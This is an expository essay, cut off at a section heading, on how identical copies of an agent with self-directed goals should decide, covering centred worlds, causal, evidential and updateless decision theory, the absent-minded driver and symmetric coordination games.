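# Acting across many copies of oneself: should copies with self-directed goals pursue a compromise?

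## What are indexical goals, and why do copies disagree?

An indexical goal is a goal whose content depends on who holds it. For example, two people who each have the goal "that I be well off" want different things, because "I" refers to a different person in each case. Such goals become puzzling when there are several copies of one agent, all with the same values and the same way of deciding. These copies don't fit neatly into either decision theory, which is about what a single agent should choose, or game theory, which is about what several agents should choose when their choices affect each other.

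Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory, gave an example in the comments on his post *Where do selfish values come from?* on the online forum LessWrong. An egoist will soon have a copy. One of the two, the chooser, will then either take 1 unit of pleasure for itself or give 2 units to the other, the recipient. With the chooser's pleasure listed first, keeping leads to (1, 0) and giving leads to (0, 2).

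The chooser ranks keeping above giving, because 1 is more than 0. The recipient ranks giving above keeping, because 2 is more than 0. So the copies rank the two outcomes in opposite ways, although each wants exactly what the other wants in the sense that matters to an egoist, namely pleasure for itself. Neither is misinformed. They can agree on every fact about the situation, including who sits where and what each act would bring about, and the disagreement remains. (The egoist who has not yet split would side with the recipient, which makes trouble later on.)

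Identical agents can disagree about what is better if their goals contain a word like "my", which refers to something different for each agent. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, compares them to two nationalists from different countries who both believe in "my country right or wrong". Their beliefs are the same when stated with "my", but opposed when "my country" is replaced with the country's name. A reader who replied to Wei Dai's post made a similar point about file offsets, the numbers that mark places in a stored file. If an offset is copied to a machine with different files, it leads to different data.

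### Goals over worlds and goals over positions

Decision theorists usually assign utilities to possible worlds, where a world is a complete way things could be. Such a goal can be written U(w), where w is the world. If all copies have the same U, they rank all worlds alike and so have a shared goal. The egoist's goal cannot be written this way, because the same world can have different values for different copies. The world in which the chooser keeps its unit is good for the chooser and worthless to the other copy.

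The standard remedy comes from Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*. Lewis had held that people believe and desire propositions, understood as sets of possible worlds, but he gave this up because of cases like that of the two gods. The gods know exactly which world they inhabit, so they know every proposition that is true there. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is, so the knowledge they lack cannot be knowledge of a proposition. Lewis then made the same argument about desire. Suppose that both gods want precisely their own world to be the actual one, and that neither cares which mountain is his. If one of them came to want to live on the tallest mountain, he would want something more, but not a new proposition.

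Lewis found a convenient way to represent the extra element in the work of the philosopher W. V. Quine. Quine had considered a cat that is running from a dog and wants to get onto a roof. If the world contains many similar cats, some on roofs and some in the jaws of dogs, we need to specify which one is "he". Quine suggested, but did not finally adopt, using centred worlds, which are worlds with a marked point. Lewis preferred to mark an inhabitant. The cat wants a centred world whose marked cat is safe on a roof and fears one whose marked cat is in the dog's jaws, and these can be the same world with different cats marked.

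For a group of copies the mark need only show which copy is meant. Call the place, time or role that distinguishes a copy from the others its position, and write i for it. An indexical goal is then a function u(w, i), the value of world w to a copy in position i. Put the chooser in Room 1 and the recipient in Room 2, and the transfer case becomes:

- u(keep, 1) = 1 and u(keep, 2) = 0
- u(give, 1) = 0 and u(give, 2) = 2

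Both copies have this whole function and differ only in the number they insert for i, so their values are the same in an exact sense. This fits Lewis's view that a theory of attitudes should describe what is in the head. His example was Heimson, a madman who believes he is the philosopher David Hume. Heimson and Hume may be in the same state of mind, each believing himself to be Hume, but only Hume is right. Likewise, two copies can be in the same state of desire even though an act that satisfies one frustrates the other.

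A copy that knows its position can drop the second variable. The chooser can rank worlds by u(w, 1) and the recipient by u(w, 2), which are two ordinary utility functions that conflict. A copy that does not know its position cannot do this. Lewis adapts John Perry's example of Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library. Lingens knows that he is either in the library at Stanford, where the way out is down, or in the Widener library at Harvard, where it is up, and that there is an amnesiac in each. In the world where both men go down, only the one at Stanford escapes, so Lingens wants to be in that world as the man at Stanford. The good and bad possibilities differ only in his location within the same world.

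According to Lewis, very little else in decision theory has to change. Probabilities and utilities attach to centred worlds instead of worlds, and the calculations stay the same. In economics, *“Chooser dependant” preferences, and attitudes de se* (Ferrante, 2008) applies the same device to Amartya Sen's observation that preferences can depend on who is choosing, and argues that the content of an indexical preference has to include the decision maker.

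Lewis went further and treated every desire as a desire about oneself. On his view, someone who wants a world without avoidable misery wants to be an inhabitant of such a world, much as someone might want to live in a better part of town. In the notation above, a shared goal would be an indexical goal that gives the same number for every position: u(w, i) = U(w) for all i. In *Selfless Desires*, Nolan (2005) objected that people also have preferences about worlds in which they never exist. He would rather that his parents had lived happily without children than that someone had tortured them to death before he was conceived, yet he has no position in either world from which to rank them. The objection seems right as a point about desire. It doesn't affect the transfer case, where both copies exist whatever the chooser does, but it is a reason to treat U(w) as a separate kind of goal rather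 than a special form of selfishness.

### Three attitudes that look alike

People who discuss copies use "selfish" for attitudes that have quite different results. An agent may care only about itself. It may care about all copies equally and not mind which of them benefits; Armstrong calls such agents copy-altruistic. Or it may care about one particular individual, such as the copy in Room 1, no matter which copy is deciding. The table applies each attitude to the transfer case.

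| What the copies care about | Chooser's value of keeping / giving | Recipient's value of keeping / giving | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only oneself | 1 / 0 | 0 / 2 | No |
| All copies equally (sum) | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 | Yes, on giving |
| The copy in Room 1 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Yes, on keeping |

Two copies that both care about the copy in Room 1 share one goal, even though it looks selfish in the chooser and self-sacrificing in the recipient. If the goal had named the copy in Room 2, both would have favoured giving. Copies can therefore agree without being generous. An agent that cares only about something impersonal, such as the number of paperclips in the world (Armstrong's example), will also agree with its copies, and it may place no value on its own welfare or theirs.

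An egoist that writes its name into its goal before being copied may not escape the disagreement. Wei Dai's post considers an agent of roughly this design, whose utility function contains a detailed description of the agent from the time of its creation. Such a description may fit both copies equally well, which raises Quine's question about the cat again. The agent then has to either add something that tells the copies apart, such as a room number, or let its goal cover both, and neither change preserves what the egoist meant by "me".

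Wei Dai also sketched an agent that starts out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation. Two copies of this agent would both favour giving while they saw the same things. Once one saw "Room 1" on its door and the other saw "Room 2", each would stop caring about the other, and the chooser would keep its unit. The copies disagree because their shared rule for revising goals gives them different goals when their observations differ.

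It is not obvious which of these attitudes copies of a real person would have. Armstrong's main case is Sleeping Beauty, who wakes on Monday and may wake again on Tuesday, after a drug has erased her memory of Monday. He doubts that the woman who wakes on Monday would necessarily give up one chocolate so that her Tuesday self could have three. He also distinguishes two versions of selfishness, which differ when the number of copies can vary. With two copies in every outcome, the simple reading of u(w, i) is enough.

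### Beliefs about position, and three ways to decide

The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. *Desire Beyond Belief*, following the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey, accordingly represents a rational agent's state of mind with two functions, one for degrees of belief (credences) and one for values. When the values have the form u(w, i), the credences must cover positions as well as worlds. A self-locating credence is a copy's degree of belief that it occupies a given position. *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability* (2020), following Lewis, formally defines self-locating credence as a probability distribution over centred worlds.

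Suppose neither copy has yet learned which room it is in, and let p be a copy's credence that it is the chooser. If the rule is for the chooser to keep, the copy expects p units for itself. If the rule is to give, it expects 2(1 − p) units. Giving is the better rule whenever p is below two thirds. At p = 1/2, the copy expects 1 unit under the giving rule and half a unit under the keeping rule.

The usual reason for choosing one half is the principle of indifference, which spreads credence evenly over possibilities that one cannot tell apart. *Against Self-Location* (2024) describes a case in which one copy has blue hair and the other green, and neither has seen its own. The question "which one am I?" can't be replaced by asking what colour hair the copy at a particular location has, because the possible answers to that second question belong to different worlds. The paper concludes that when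 all the facts about the world are fixed and only "which one am I?" is open, no assignment of credences is rationally compelling. Anyone who accepts this needs some other reason for weighing the two positions equally. But p need not be exactly one half, since any value under two thirds favours giving.

We say that an agent is at the prior standpoint before it is copied, and that each copy stays there until it learns its position. A copy that knows its position is an informed copy. The three main decision theories differ on how an agent should use this knowledge and the fact that other copies reason as it does.

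Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects best serve your goals. An informed chooser who follows CDT keeps the unit, because giving it away causes nothing good for the chooser.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act you would most welcome as news, taking into account what it indicates about other copies. In the transfer case only one copy acts, so giving would not be good news for an informed chooser, who therefore keeps the unit under EDT too. The two theories recommend different acts when both copies have the same option. If both keep, each has 1 unit, and if both give, each has 2. If only one gives, it has nothing and the other has 3. Under CDT each copy keeps, because keeping adds 1 unit to whatever it gets from the other copy's act. Under EDT each copy treats its own choice as evidence of the other's, so it expects 2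 units from giving and 1 from keeping, and it gives. Armstrong writes that a causal reasoner ignores her copies' decisions because she does not cause them, while an evidential reasoner takes them into account.

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed, you follow the policy that was best from the prior standpoint, whatever you have learned since. A policy specifies an action, possibly a random one, for each thing a copy might observe. If the two positions get equal weight, the best policy in the original transfer case is "give if you are the chooser", and a chooser who follows UDT gives even after reading the number on its door. UDT in its usual form works with goals over whole worlds, so anyone applying it to egoists must first decide how much weight each position gets.

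### One coordinated agent or several bargaining parties

Pareto efficiency, the most familiar test for group choices, does not settle what the group should do either. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no available alternative makes one party better off without making another worse off. Keeping is efficient because giving would leave the chooser 1 unit worse off, and giving is efficient because keeping would leave the recipient 2 units worse off. Randomising between them is also efficient. If the chooser gives with probability q, the chooser expects 1 − q units and the recipient expects 2q, so any change in q helps one at the other's expense.

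One of two rival ways to model the group treats the copies as a single coordinated agent that acts in several places. This agent has one policy for all positions and judges it by a single function that combines the values u(w, i). If the function weights those values equally, the agent gives.

In the rival model, each position is a separate party with its own utility function, u(w, 1) or u(w, 2), and the two parties bargain. A bargain has to improve on the disagreement point, the payoffs the parties get if they reach no compromise. The chooser can secure 1 unit without anyone's consent, so the disagreement point is (1, 0). The recipient has nothing to offer in exchange for that unit, so the chooser keeps it.

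Armstrong's paper contains a reason for each model. He points out that identical agents who follow identical strategies cannot gain, in expectation, at each other's expense, so they have nothing to negotiate about. Agents who differ can quarrel over who should get most of the gains, which turns a simple decision into a negotiation. Copies with indexical goals are identical agents until they learn their positions, after which their interests conflict as those of strangers would.

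Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that agents who cooperate because their decisions are correlated should all maximise the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions. Parties who adopt such a sum, called a compromise utility function, then behave like one agent, leaving only the weights in dispute. In the transfer case, let the chooser's weight be k and the recipient's 1 − k. Keeping then scores k and giving scores 2(1 − k), so giving scores higher whenever k is below two thirds. Equal weights meet that condition, but an informed chooser who already has the 1 unit has no selfish reason to accept any k below two thirds.

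## Are many copies one player or several?

Game theory can model a group of copies as one player who acts in several places, as a team whose members all receive the same payoff, or as separate players with their own payoffs. The choice of model matters little when the copies share a goal, but much more when their goals are self-directed, because each copy may then have a reason to abandon the policy that is best for the group.

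### Three models

The one-player model starts with a list of positions, what a copy would observe in each, and one utility function U(w) for the whole group. Copies that observe the same thing must follow the same instruction, which may be to toss a coin. A solution is a policy that maximizes expected utility from the prior standpoint.

Game theorists mostly use this model for people who forget, a condition they call imperfect recall. Someone who cannot remember whether she has already acted is in much the same position as two copies who cannot tell which of them they are. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, also mention an older reading, due to Isbell, that is closer to the case of copies. Here the player is an organisation whose many agents have the same interests and act on different occasions. Agents in different situations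 may have to act on the same instruction, either because the organisation has to keep its instructions simple or because its agents cannot easily communicate.

In the team model, each copy is a player that makes its own choice, but every outcome gives all players the same payoff. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no player would gain by changing only its own policy. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) repeats an observation by the economists Marschak and Radner that a combination with the highest common payoff is always an equilibrium. If one player could raise the payoff alone, it would not have been the highest.

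A team can be in equilibrium and still do badly. Emmons and colleagues imagine two self-driving taxis that earn 1 if they drive to the same place and 0 if they don't. If both toss coins to choose between two destinations, they earn 1/2 on average. Neither can improve on this alone, because the other taxi's coin makes every choice equally good. But they would earn 1 if both drove to the first destination. It therefore makes sense for a team of copies to look for the best symmetric policy, the best one for all of them to follow at once, rather than just any equilibrium.

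In the third model, the copies are separate players, and the copy in position i has the payoff u(w, i). The game is symmetric if players who swap policies also swap payoffs. The solution is again a Nash equilibrium, but each player now judges a change in its policy by its own payoff. If the copies all decide in the same way and have observed nothing that tells them apart, we should expect a symmetric equilibrium, in which they all follow the same policy.

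The first two models are closely related. Emmons and colleagues credit Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) with showing that we can interpret a one-player game with imperfect recall as a game between several agents who use the same policy. In *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues likewise treat forgetful individuals and certain teams as examples of the same problem. The third model differs more, since its players no longer want the same outcome.

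### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's main example is a man who sits in a bar planning his drive home. To get home, he has to leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area and is worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, which is worth 1. He cannot tell the exits apart, and when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed the other.

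If he does not randomise, he can plan either to leave whenever he reaches an exit, which gives him 0, or never to leave, which gives him 1. Getting home would require him to do different things at two places that he cannot tell apart. A coin makes this possible some of the time: if he tosses one at each exit, he expects 1.25. More generally, suppose he continues with probability p at any exit he reaches. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so he expects

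4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Following Isbell, Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomising can beat every deterministic plan only if a single course of events can lead through two positions that the player cannot distinguish; forgetting a fact is not enough. Two copies in identical rooms meet this condition because a single course of events contains both.

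The paradox appears when the driver reaches an exit and reconsiders. Under his plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second on two thirds of his trips. Over many trips, three fifths of the exits he encounters are first exits, so a credence of 3/5 that he is at the first exit seems reasonable. Suppose he now picks a new probability p of continuing, for this exit and any later one. From the first exit he expects 4p − 3p², as before. From the second he expects 4 − 3p, because he gets 1 if he continues and 4 if he leaves. The average, with weights 3/5 and 2/5, is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 9/5, compared with 8/5 if he keeps to the plan.

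So at the exit he wants to leave twice as often as he planned to in the bar. He still wants the same things, and nothing has happened except that he has reached an exit, as he knew he would.

The original plan becomes acceptable again if we divide the driver into several selves, one for each exit. Each self controls only what happens at its own exit and assumes that any other self will follow the plan. If a self leaves, it gets 4 with probability 2/5 and 0 otherwise, so it expects 8/5. If it continues at the first exit, it expects 2, because the self at the second exit will leave with probability 1/3 and continue with probability 2/3. If it continues at the second exit, it gets 1. Continuing therefore also has an expected payoff of (3/5)·2 + (2/5)·1 = 8/5, so no self has a reason to change its probability of leaving.

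Piccione and Rubinstein prove the general result that any plan that is best from the prior standpoint is also acceptable, in this sense, to each self that acts under it. They call this test of acceptability the modified multiself approach. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) attributes the approach to Aumann and summarises it as requiring that the driver control only her current action. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends it to games with several forgetful players. Such games may have no ordinary equilibrium, but every finite one has an equilibrium of the modified kind.

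Piccione and Rubinstein also describe the opposite assumption, on which the driver expects to do at any later exit whatever he decides to do now. The only rule he would not want to revise under this assumption is to leave with probability 5/9. Its expected payoff, calculated at the bar, is 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the 4/3 he could have had. They find some appeal in both assumptions and think neither is always right.

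The driver's credence also matters. Suppose he divides each trip's probability equally between the exits it contains. Under the plan, a third of his trips include only the first exit and two thirds include both, so his credence that he is at the first exit is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. A self that controls only its own exit now expects 4/3 from leaving and 5/3 from continuing, so it rejects the plan and always continues. But if the driver keeps these credences and assumes that his present choice settles what he does at both exits, he again expects 4p − 3p², and the plan is best.

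Whether the driver agrees with his earlier plan therefore depends on how his beliefs are paired with his decision theory. His reasoning supports the plan if he bases his credences on how often he encounters each exit and assumes he controls one exit at a time, or if he bases them on whole trips and assumes he controls both exits. He disagrees with the plan only when he mixes the credences from one pairing with the assumption from the other.

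Later work has studied these pairings more generally. *Imperfect-Recall Games* describes the assumption of separate control as CDT, because changing one's action at the current exit does not cause any change at the others. According to the same paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) are among those who have asked which combinations of beliefs and decision theory protect an agent from a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent accepts one by one but that together lose money. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) draws on their work and examines two kinds of equilibrium. The plan that is best as judged before the game starts is an equilibrium of both kinds. The two kinds differ only in games where a player can pass through indistinguishable positions.

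This result is reassuring for copies with a shared goal. If a copy knows how the group should act as one player and reasons in one of the compatible ways, it does not have to overrule its own judgement when its turn comes. But the proof depends on all the driver's selves receiving the payoff at the end of the trip.

### How identical copies can do different things

The driver could use only his coin to distinguish the exits, but copies sometimes have something better. In Wei Dai's vaccine case, someone copies you in your sleep, and you both wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A to whoever presses it, button B gives them vaccine B, and button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the clone. You want at least one of you to have an effective vaccine.

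Suppose exactly one of the vaccines works, and each is equally likely to work. If both copies press A, the probability that someone is immune is 1/2. If each copy tosses its own coin to choose between A and B, they choose the same vaccine half the time and different vaccines otherwise, so the probability is (1/2)(1/2) + (1/2)(1) = 3/4. If both press C, the probability is 1.

In this last case, both copies press the same button, and neither knows whether it is the original (position 1) or the clone (position 2). A copy can follow a policy such as "have vaccine A if in position 1" without knowing its position, as long as something in its surroundings, here the apparatus, responds to that position.

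How much the third button is worth depends on what the copies care about.

| Policy of both copies | Chance that at least one is immune | Chance that a given copy is immune | Expected number of immune copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Toss separate coins | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Press C | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

An egoist is indifferent between the three policies because its own chance is one half under each, so it would neither gain nor lose by agreeing to press C. Copies that care about the total number of immune copies are also indifferent. Only a goal that concerns the pattern across both rooms, such as having at least one survivor, favours C.

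Wei Dai used the case to show that we cannot assign a utility to "I get vaccine A" by itself, since its value depends on which vaccine the other copy gets. We therefore cannot value the act separately in each position and then average the results by self-locating credence. We can assign utilities to outcomes that cover both rooms, but then which room I am in no longer affects the calculation. The one-player model works this way, comparing policies by their effects on whole worlds.

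A reader's reply to Wei Dai contains a simpler version. Two people sit in separate rooms with buttons labelled "1", "2" and "my room number". They don't know their room numbers, but know that they differ. Each receives $100 if the buttons they press stand for different numbers, and nothing otherwise. If both press "1", they fail. If they toss coins to choose between "1" and "2", they succeed half the time. If both press "my room number", they always succeed. Egoists have a positive reason to press "my room number" here, because success pays both of them.

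Breaking the symmetry is not always worth the risk. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that must each choose a, b or c. The team earns 1 if all choose a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c. Anything else earns nothing. If the robots have no labels to tell them apart and try for the larger prize, their best strategy is for each to choose b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise. This succeeds only about 39% of the time. The robots should therefore all choose a, even though a team that could appoint one member to choose b would earn slightly more.

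Even where tossing coins helps, the result can be unstable. In another version of the taxi example, one group of passengers wants to go home and another wants to go to work. The taxis earn 2 if they serve both groups and 1 if they drive to the same place, so tossing separate coins earns 1.5 on average. This is the best symmetric policy, and neither taxi can improve on it alone. But if one taxi becomes even slightly more likely to serve the home group, the other does best by always serving the work group. Emmons and colleagues prove that, apart from certain degenerate games, a locally best symmetric policy in a common-payoff game withstands small joint departures only if it is deterministic. In their experiments with randomly generated games, the best policy they found was random, and therefore unstable in this sense, in 36% to 60% of cases. Copies that share a goal can benefit from this instability,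 because any difference they can find between their positions lets them do better than the coins.

### Why updateless decision theory chooses whole policies

Labels caused a problem for the first version of updateless decision theory. As Wei Dai originally formulated it, an agent that observes o chooses the action a that maximises

E(u | the policy does a when it observes o),

where E is the expected value calculated from the prior standpoint. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, call this version UDT 1.0. The agent chooses only one entry of its policy, the response to o, and has to treat its responses to other observations as something to predict.

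Wei Dai found a case where this fails. Two copies of an agent share a goal. One sees "1" and the other sees "2", and they succeed only if one answers A and the other answers B. The copy that sees "1" knows that the other reasons as it does, but the other is reasoning about a different input, so the first copy can't infer the other's answer from its own inclination to answer A. Neither copy has a reason to prefer A to B.

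Demski and colleagues give a numerical example of a similar failure. You ask an agent to press a red or a green button, erase its memory of doing so, tell it this is the second time, and ask again. The agent knows it gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability g to its other instance pressing green, then pressing green is worth 10g and pressing red is worth 5(1 − g), so an agent that follows UDT 1.0 presses red whenever g is below one third. If both instances expect red, both press red, and each has predicted the other correctly.

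If the agent could not tell the two occasions apart, it would have a single observation and a single entry to choose, so UDT 1.0 would always press green. The error arises because the agent is told that this is the second time. Once copies can observe their positions, they no longer automatically act as one, even if their goals agree completely.

In *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*, Wei Dai changed the theory so that the agent first sets its observation aside. It considers every possible mapping from observations to actions and finds the policy π that maximises

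E(u | the agent's whole policy is π).

It then looks up what π prescribes for the observation it actually made. This version, UDT 1.1, presses green on both occasions. In the case with different inputs, two policies are equally good: answer A to "1" and B to "2", or the reverse. The agent chooses between them by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. Both copies apply the same rule to the same list of policies, so they choose the same policy.

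Treating the driver as several selves needed a similar correction. Piccione and Rubinstein note that no single self can gain by departing from a best plan, but that the same is true of some inferior plans. In one of their examples, a person makes two choices and forgets the first before making the second. The better plan is to go right both times, but someone who expects to go left the second time does best to go left the first time, and someone who believes they went left the first time does best to go left again. Going left is a mistake only a comparison of whole plans reveals.

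Choosing a whole policy can take a lot of computation. With two actions and 20 possible observations, there are more than a million deterministic policies, and the number doubles with each further observation. Demski and colleagues argue that no powerful agent could realistically choose its response to every situation in a single computation. They also point out that an agent following UDT 1.1 hardly reasons about its other instances, because one maximisation has already fixed what all of them do. The theory solves the coordination problem by treating the copies as one player from the start. This seems right when the copies share a goal, since every copy would approve of the result.

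### Two copies and one prize

Now suppose two egoistic copies can each claim or yield a single prize worth 1. If only one claims, it gets the prize and the other gets nothing. If both yield, neither gets anything. If both claim, they fight and each loses 1.

In the model with separate players, if the other copy claims with probability q, claiming is worth (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q and yielding is worth 0. A copy therefore prefers to claim when q is below 1/2 and to yield when q is above 1/2. In the only symmetric equilibrium, both copies claim with probability 1/2, and each has an expected payoff of 0 because the expected loss from fighting cancels the expected gain from the prize.

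A single player who chose a policy for both positions would do better. If both copies claim with probability q, each gets the prize alone with probability q(1 − q) and fights with probability q², so each expects

q(1 − q) − q² = q − 2q².

This is highest at q = 1/4, where it equals 1/8. We do not need to decide how to weigh the two positions against each other, because the formula is the same for both. (When a policy favours one position, we do need weights, and a copy that doesn't know its position might obtain them by averaging.)

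Each copy is better off when both claim with probability 1/4 than with probability 1/2, but each would gain by leaving the policy. If the other copy claims with probability 1/4, a copy that claims for certain expects 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, four times what the policy gives it. If both copies claim for this reason, they fight and each loses 1.

The copies would have no such temptation if each cared equally about both of them. Their common payoff would then be the sum of what the two receive: 1 if exactly one claims, 0 if both yield and −2 if both claim. The best symmetric policy is still to claim with probability 1/4. If the other copy follows it, claiming gives an average total of 3/4 − 2/4 = 1/4. Yielding also gives 1/4, because the other copy then wins the prize a quarter of the time. So the policy is an equilibrium for copies with this shared goal. An egoist wants to deviate because it counts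 the extra 1/2 it expects from claiming and ignores that claiming lowers the other copy's expected payoff by 1/2.

Emmons and colleagues prove that the best symmetric policy is an equilibrium in every common-payoff game. Suppose, for contradiction, that one copy could raise the common payoff by switching to some other action. If all the copies shift a small probability ε to that action, the chance that exactly one of them switches is roughly proportional to ε, while the chance that two or more do is roughly proportional to ε². When ε is small enough, the benefit of a single switch outweighs any harm from several switches at once, so the joint shift would improve on the policy, which therefore wasn't the best symmetric one.

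This argument fails for indexical goals because it matters who switches. At q = 1/4, a copy gains 1/2 if it alone switches from yielding to claiming, but loses 1/2 if only the other copy does. A small joint shift makes both events equally likely, so it brings no benefit and the policy remains best for the group. A copy that shifts alone can get the gain without the loss. For the same reason, Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem about the driver does not apply to the prize case, since the driver's selves all have the same payoff, unlike the copies.

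The strength of the temptation depends on how far the copies' interests diverge. Emmons and colleagues show that if the players' payoffs are equal to within some small amount, no player can gain more than a fixed multiple of that amount by leaving the best symmetric policy. Wei Dai proposed a game in which the divergence is mild. Two agents who differ only in their preferences get nothing unless they choose different actions, in which case the one that chose D gets 5 and the one that chose C gets 4. If they can randomise, the best common policy is to choose D with probability 1/2, which gives each 2.25. Separate players would choose D with probability 5/9 in equilibrium and get about 2.22, so they lose very little by ignoring each other's interests. They lose far more by having no label to assign them roles, because both would get at least 4 if they could agree on who takes which.

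Wei Dai excluded randomising from his game and could see no principled way for the agents to settle on one of the two good outcomes. UDT 1.1 breaks ties with a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, which is harmless when both policies are equally good for everyone. The rule is harder to defend to the copy that gets 4, and harder still to a copy that doesn't get the prize.

In the prize case, a shared coin toss can remove both the waste and the unfairness. Suppose both copies see the same toss and know their positions, and the rule is that copy 1 claims on heads and copy 2 on tails. Each expects 1/2, four times the most they could get by randomising separately. Neither has a reason to break the rule after the toss. The winner would give up 1 by yielding, and the loser would get −1 instead of 0 by claiming, because that would start a fight. So the arrangement is stable even if the copies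 are separate players who care only about themselves.

The coin would not achieve this without the labels, because two copies that see the same toss and have nothing to distinguish them will both claim or both yield. With the coin alone, their best policy is never to claim, which gives them 0. Separate coins would do better because they sometimes land differently. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) makes a similar distinction between policies that randomise separately at each decision and policies that correlate actions across different observations, as a team does when it coordinates in advance. The copies can use this kind of correlation to act differently only if they observe different things.

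A trusted third party could distinguish the copies by tossing a coin and telling one to claim and the other to yield. The copies would not need to know their positions beforehand, because the instructions would serve as labels. Each would do best to obey if it expected the other to.

The copies can also avoid fights by using a label instead of a coin. Under the rule "the copy in position 1 claims", the first copy gets 1 and the second gets 0, and neither can gain by breaking the rule alone. A copy that doesn't yet know its position, and weights each position equally, values this rule at 1/2, the same as the shared coin. Once the copies know their positions, the first prefers the fixed rule and the second prefers the coin. Both arrangements are Pareto-efficient equilibria, so the copies would have to bargain over which to adopt.

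## What should copies do when none knows which one it is?

The two copies with one prize had something to bargain over because each knew its position. Now suppose there are N copies, their actions don't affect that number, and none knows which position it occupies. Purely selfish copies can then all favour the same compromise without bargaining.

Take some policy and suppose that all N copies follow it. Write u(i) for the expected utility that this brings the copy in position i, allowing for any coin tosses and any uncertainty about the world. Each copy wants only its own payoff, but it doesn't know which of the N payoffs that is. If its credence that it occupies position i is q(i), it values the policy at

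q(1)u(1) + q(2)u(2) + … + q(N)u(N).

If it thinks all positions equally likely, each q(i) is 1/N and the value becomes

[u(1) + u(2) + … + u(N)] / N,

which is the plain average of the copies' utilities. Every copy does the same calculation, so they all rank the policies in the same order. They behave as if they had adopted a compromise utility function with equal weights, although nobody has made an offer or a concession. As long as N is fixed, the policy with the highest average also has the highest total.

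Adding up utilities normally requires comparing one party's utility with another's, which Oesterheld says is difficult for different agents. This is less of a problem for copies because they all have the same utility function u(w, i), and that function already compares being in position 1 in one world with being in position 2 in another.

Ranking policies by their average utility can favor unequal outcomes. Suppose three copies must choose between a policy that gives 9 units of utility to the copy in position 1 and none to the others, and a policy that gives 2 units to each. The first averages 3 and the second 2, so all three copies prefer the first, although two of them will get nothing. The utilities should already reflect any reluctance to gamble.

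The derivation uses three assumptions:

- The copies' decisions are linked: whatever one copy does, the others do too, because the same procedure produces all their decisions.
- Each copy evaluates policies. It judges an option by what happens when all the copies take it, and not by the effects of its own act alone.
- Each copy gives equal credence to every position.

A copy can be certain that the others will do as it does and still consistently think that only the effects of its own act should count.

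### The two-way gift

In the two-way gift, each of two copies can either keep 1 unit or give 2 units to the other. The table lists the deciding copy's payoff first.

| | The other gives | The other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| This copy gives | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| This copy keeps | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the copies are linked and don't randomise, they can only reach (2, 2) or (1, 1), so each does better if both give. Tossing coins doesn't help, because if both give with probability g, each expects to keep 1 − g and receive 2g, for a total of 1 + g, which is highest when both give for certain. Separate coins are useful when the copies need to act differently, as in the prize case, but here they need to act the same way.

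The equal credences make no difference in this example. When both copies give, each gets 2 in either position, so a copy that was 99% sure of its position would value the policy just as highly. The example therefore tests only the first two assumptions.

The argument for giving became widely known through Douglas Hofstadter's June 1983 column in *Scientific American*, reprinted in his *Metamagical Themas* (1985), though Oesterheld traces the basic idea to Davis (1977) and Horgan (1981). Hofstadter had asked twenty friends to send him one letter each, C to cooperate or D to defect, without consulting anyone. Each friend's letter counted as a move against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators earned $3 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator earned $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Everyone would therefore get $57 if all cooperated and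 $19 if all defected.

Hofstadter argued that if reasoning alone settles the question, everyone who reasons correctly will reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren in different counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without communicating. In that case, either everyone cooperates or everyone defects, and a selfish player prefers that everyone cooperate. He called a group of reasoners superrational if each takes into account that they all reason in this way.

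Most of his friends disagreed. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each, and some of those six had other motives, such as not wanting to appear in print as a defector. One defector, Scott Buresh, came very close to Hofstadter's argument. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed that the others were like him, and predicted six or seven cooperators. He then worked out that defecting against such a group would pay about three times as much as cooperating, so he defected. He had used his inclination to cooperate to predict what the others would do, but he didn't consider that they might also reach his final decision, as an exact copy of him would have. The experiment is therefore evidence that the decisions of clever friends are not closely linked, but it provides little evidence about copies.

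### Why a causal reasoner keeps

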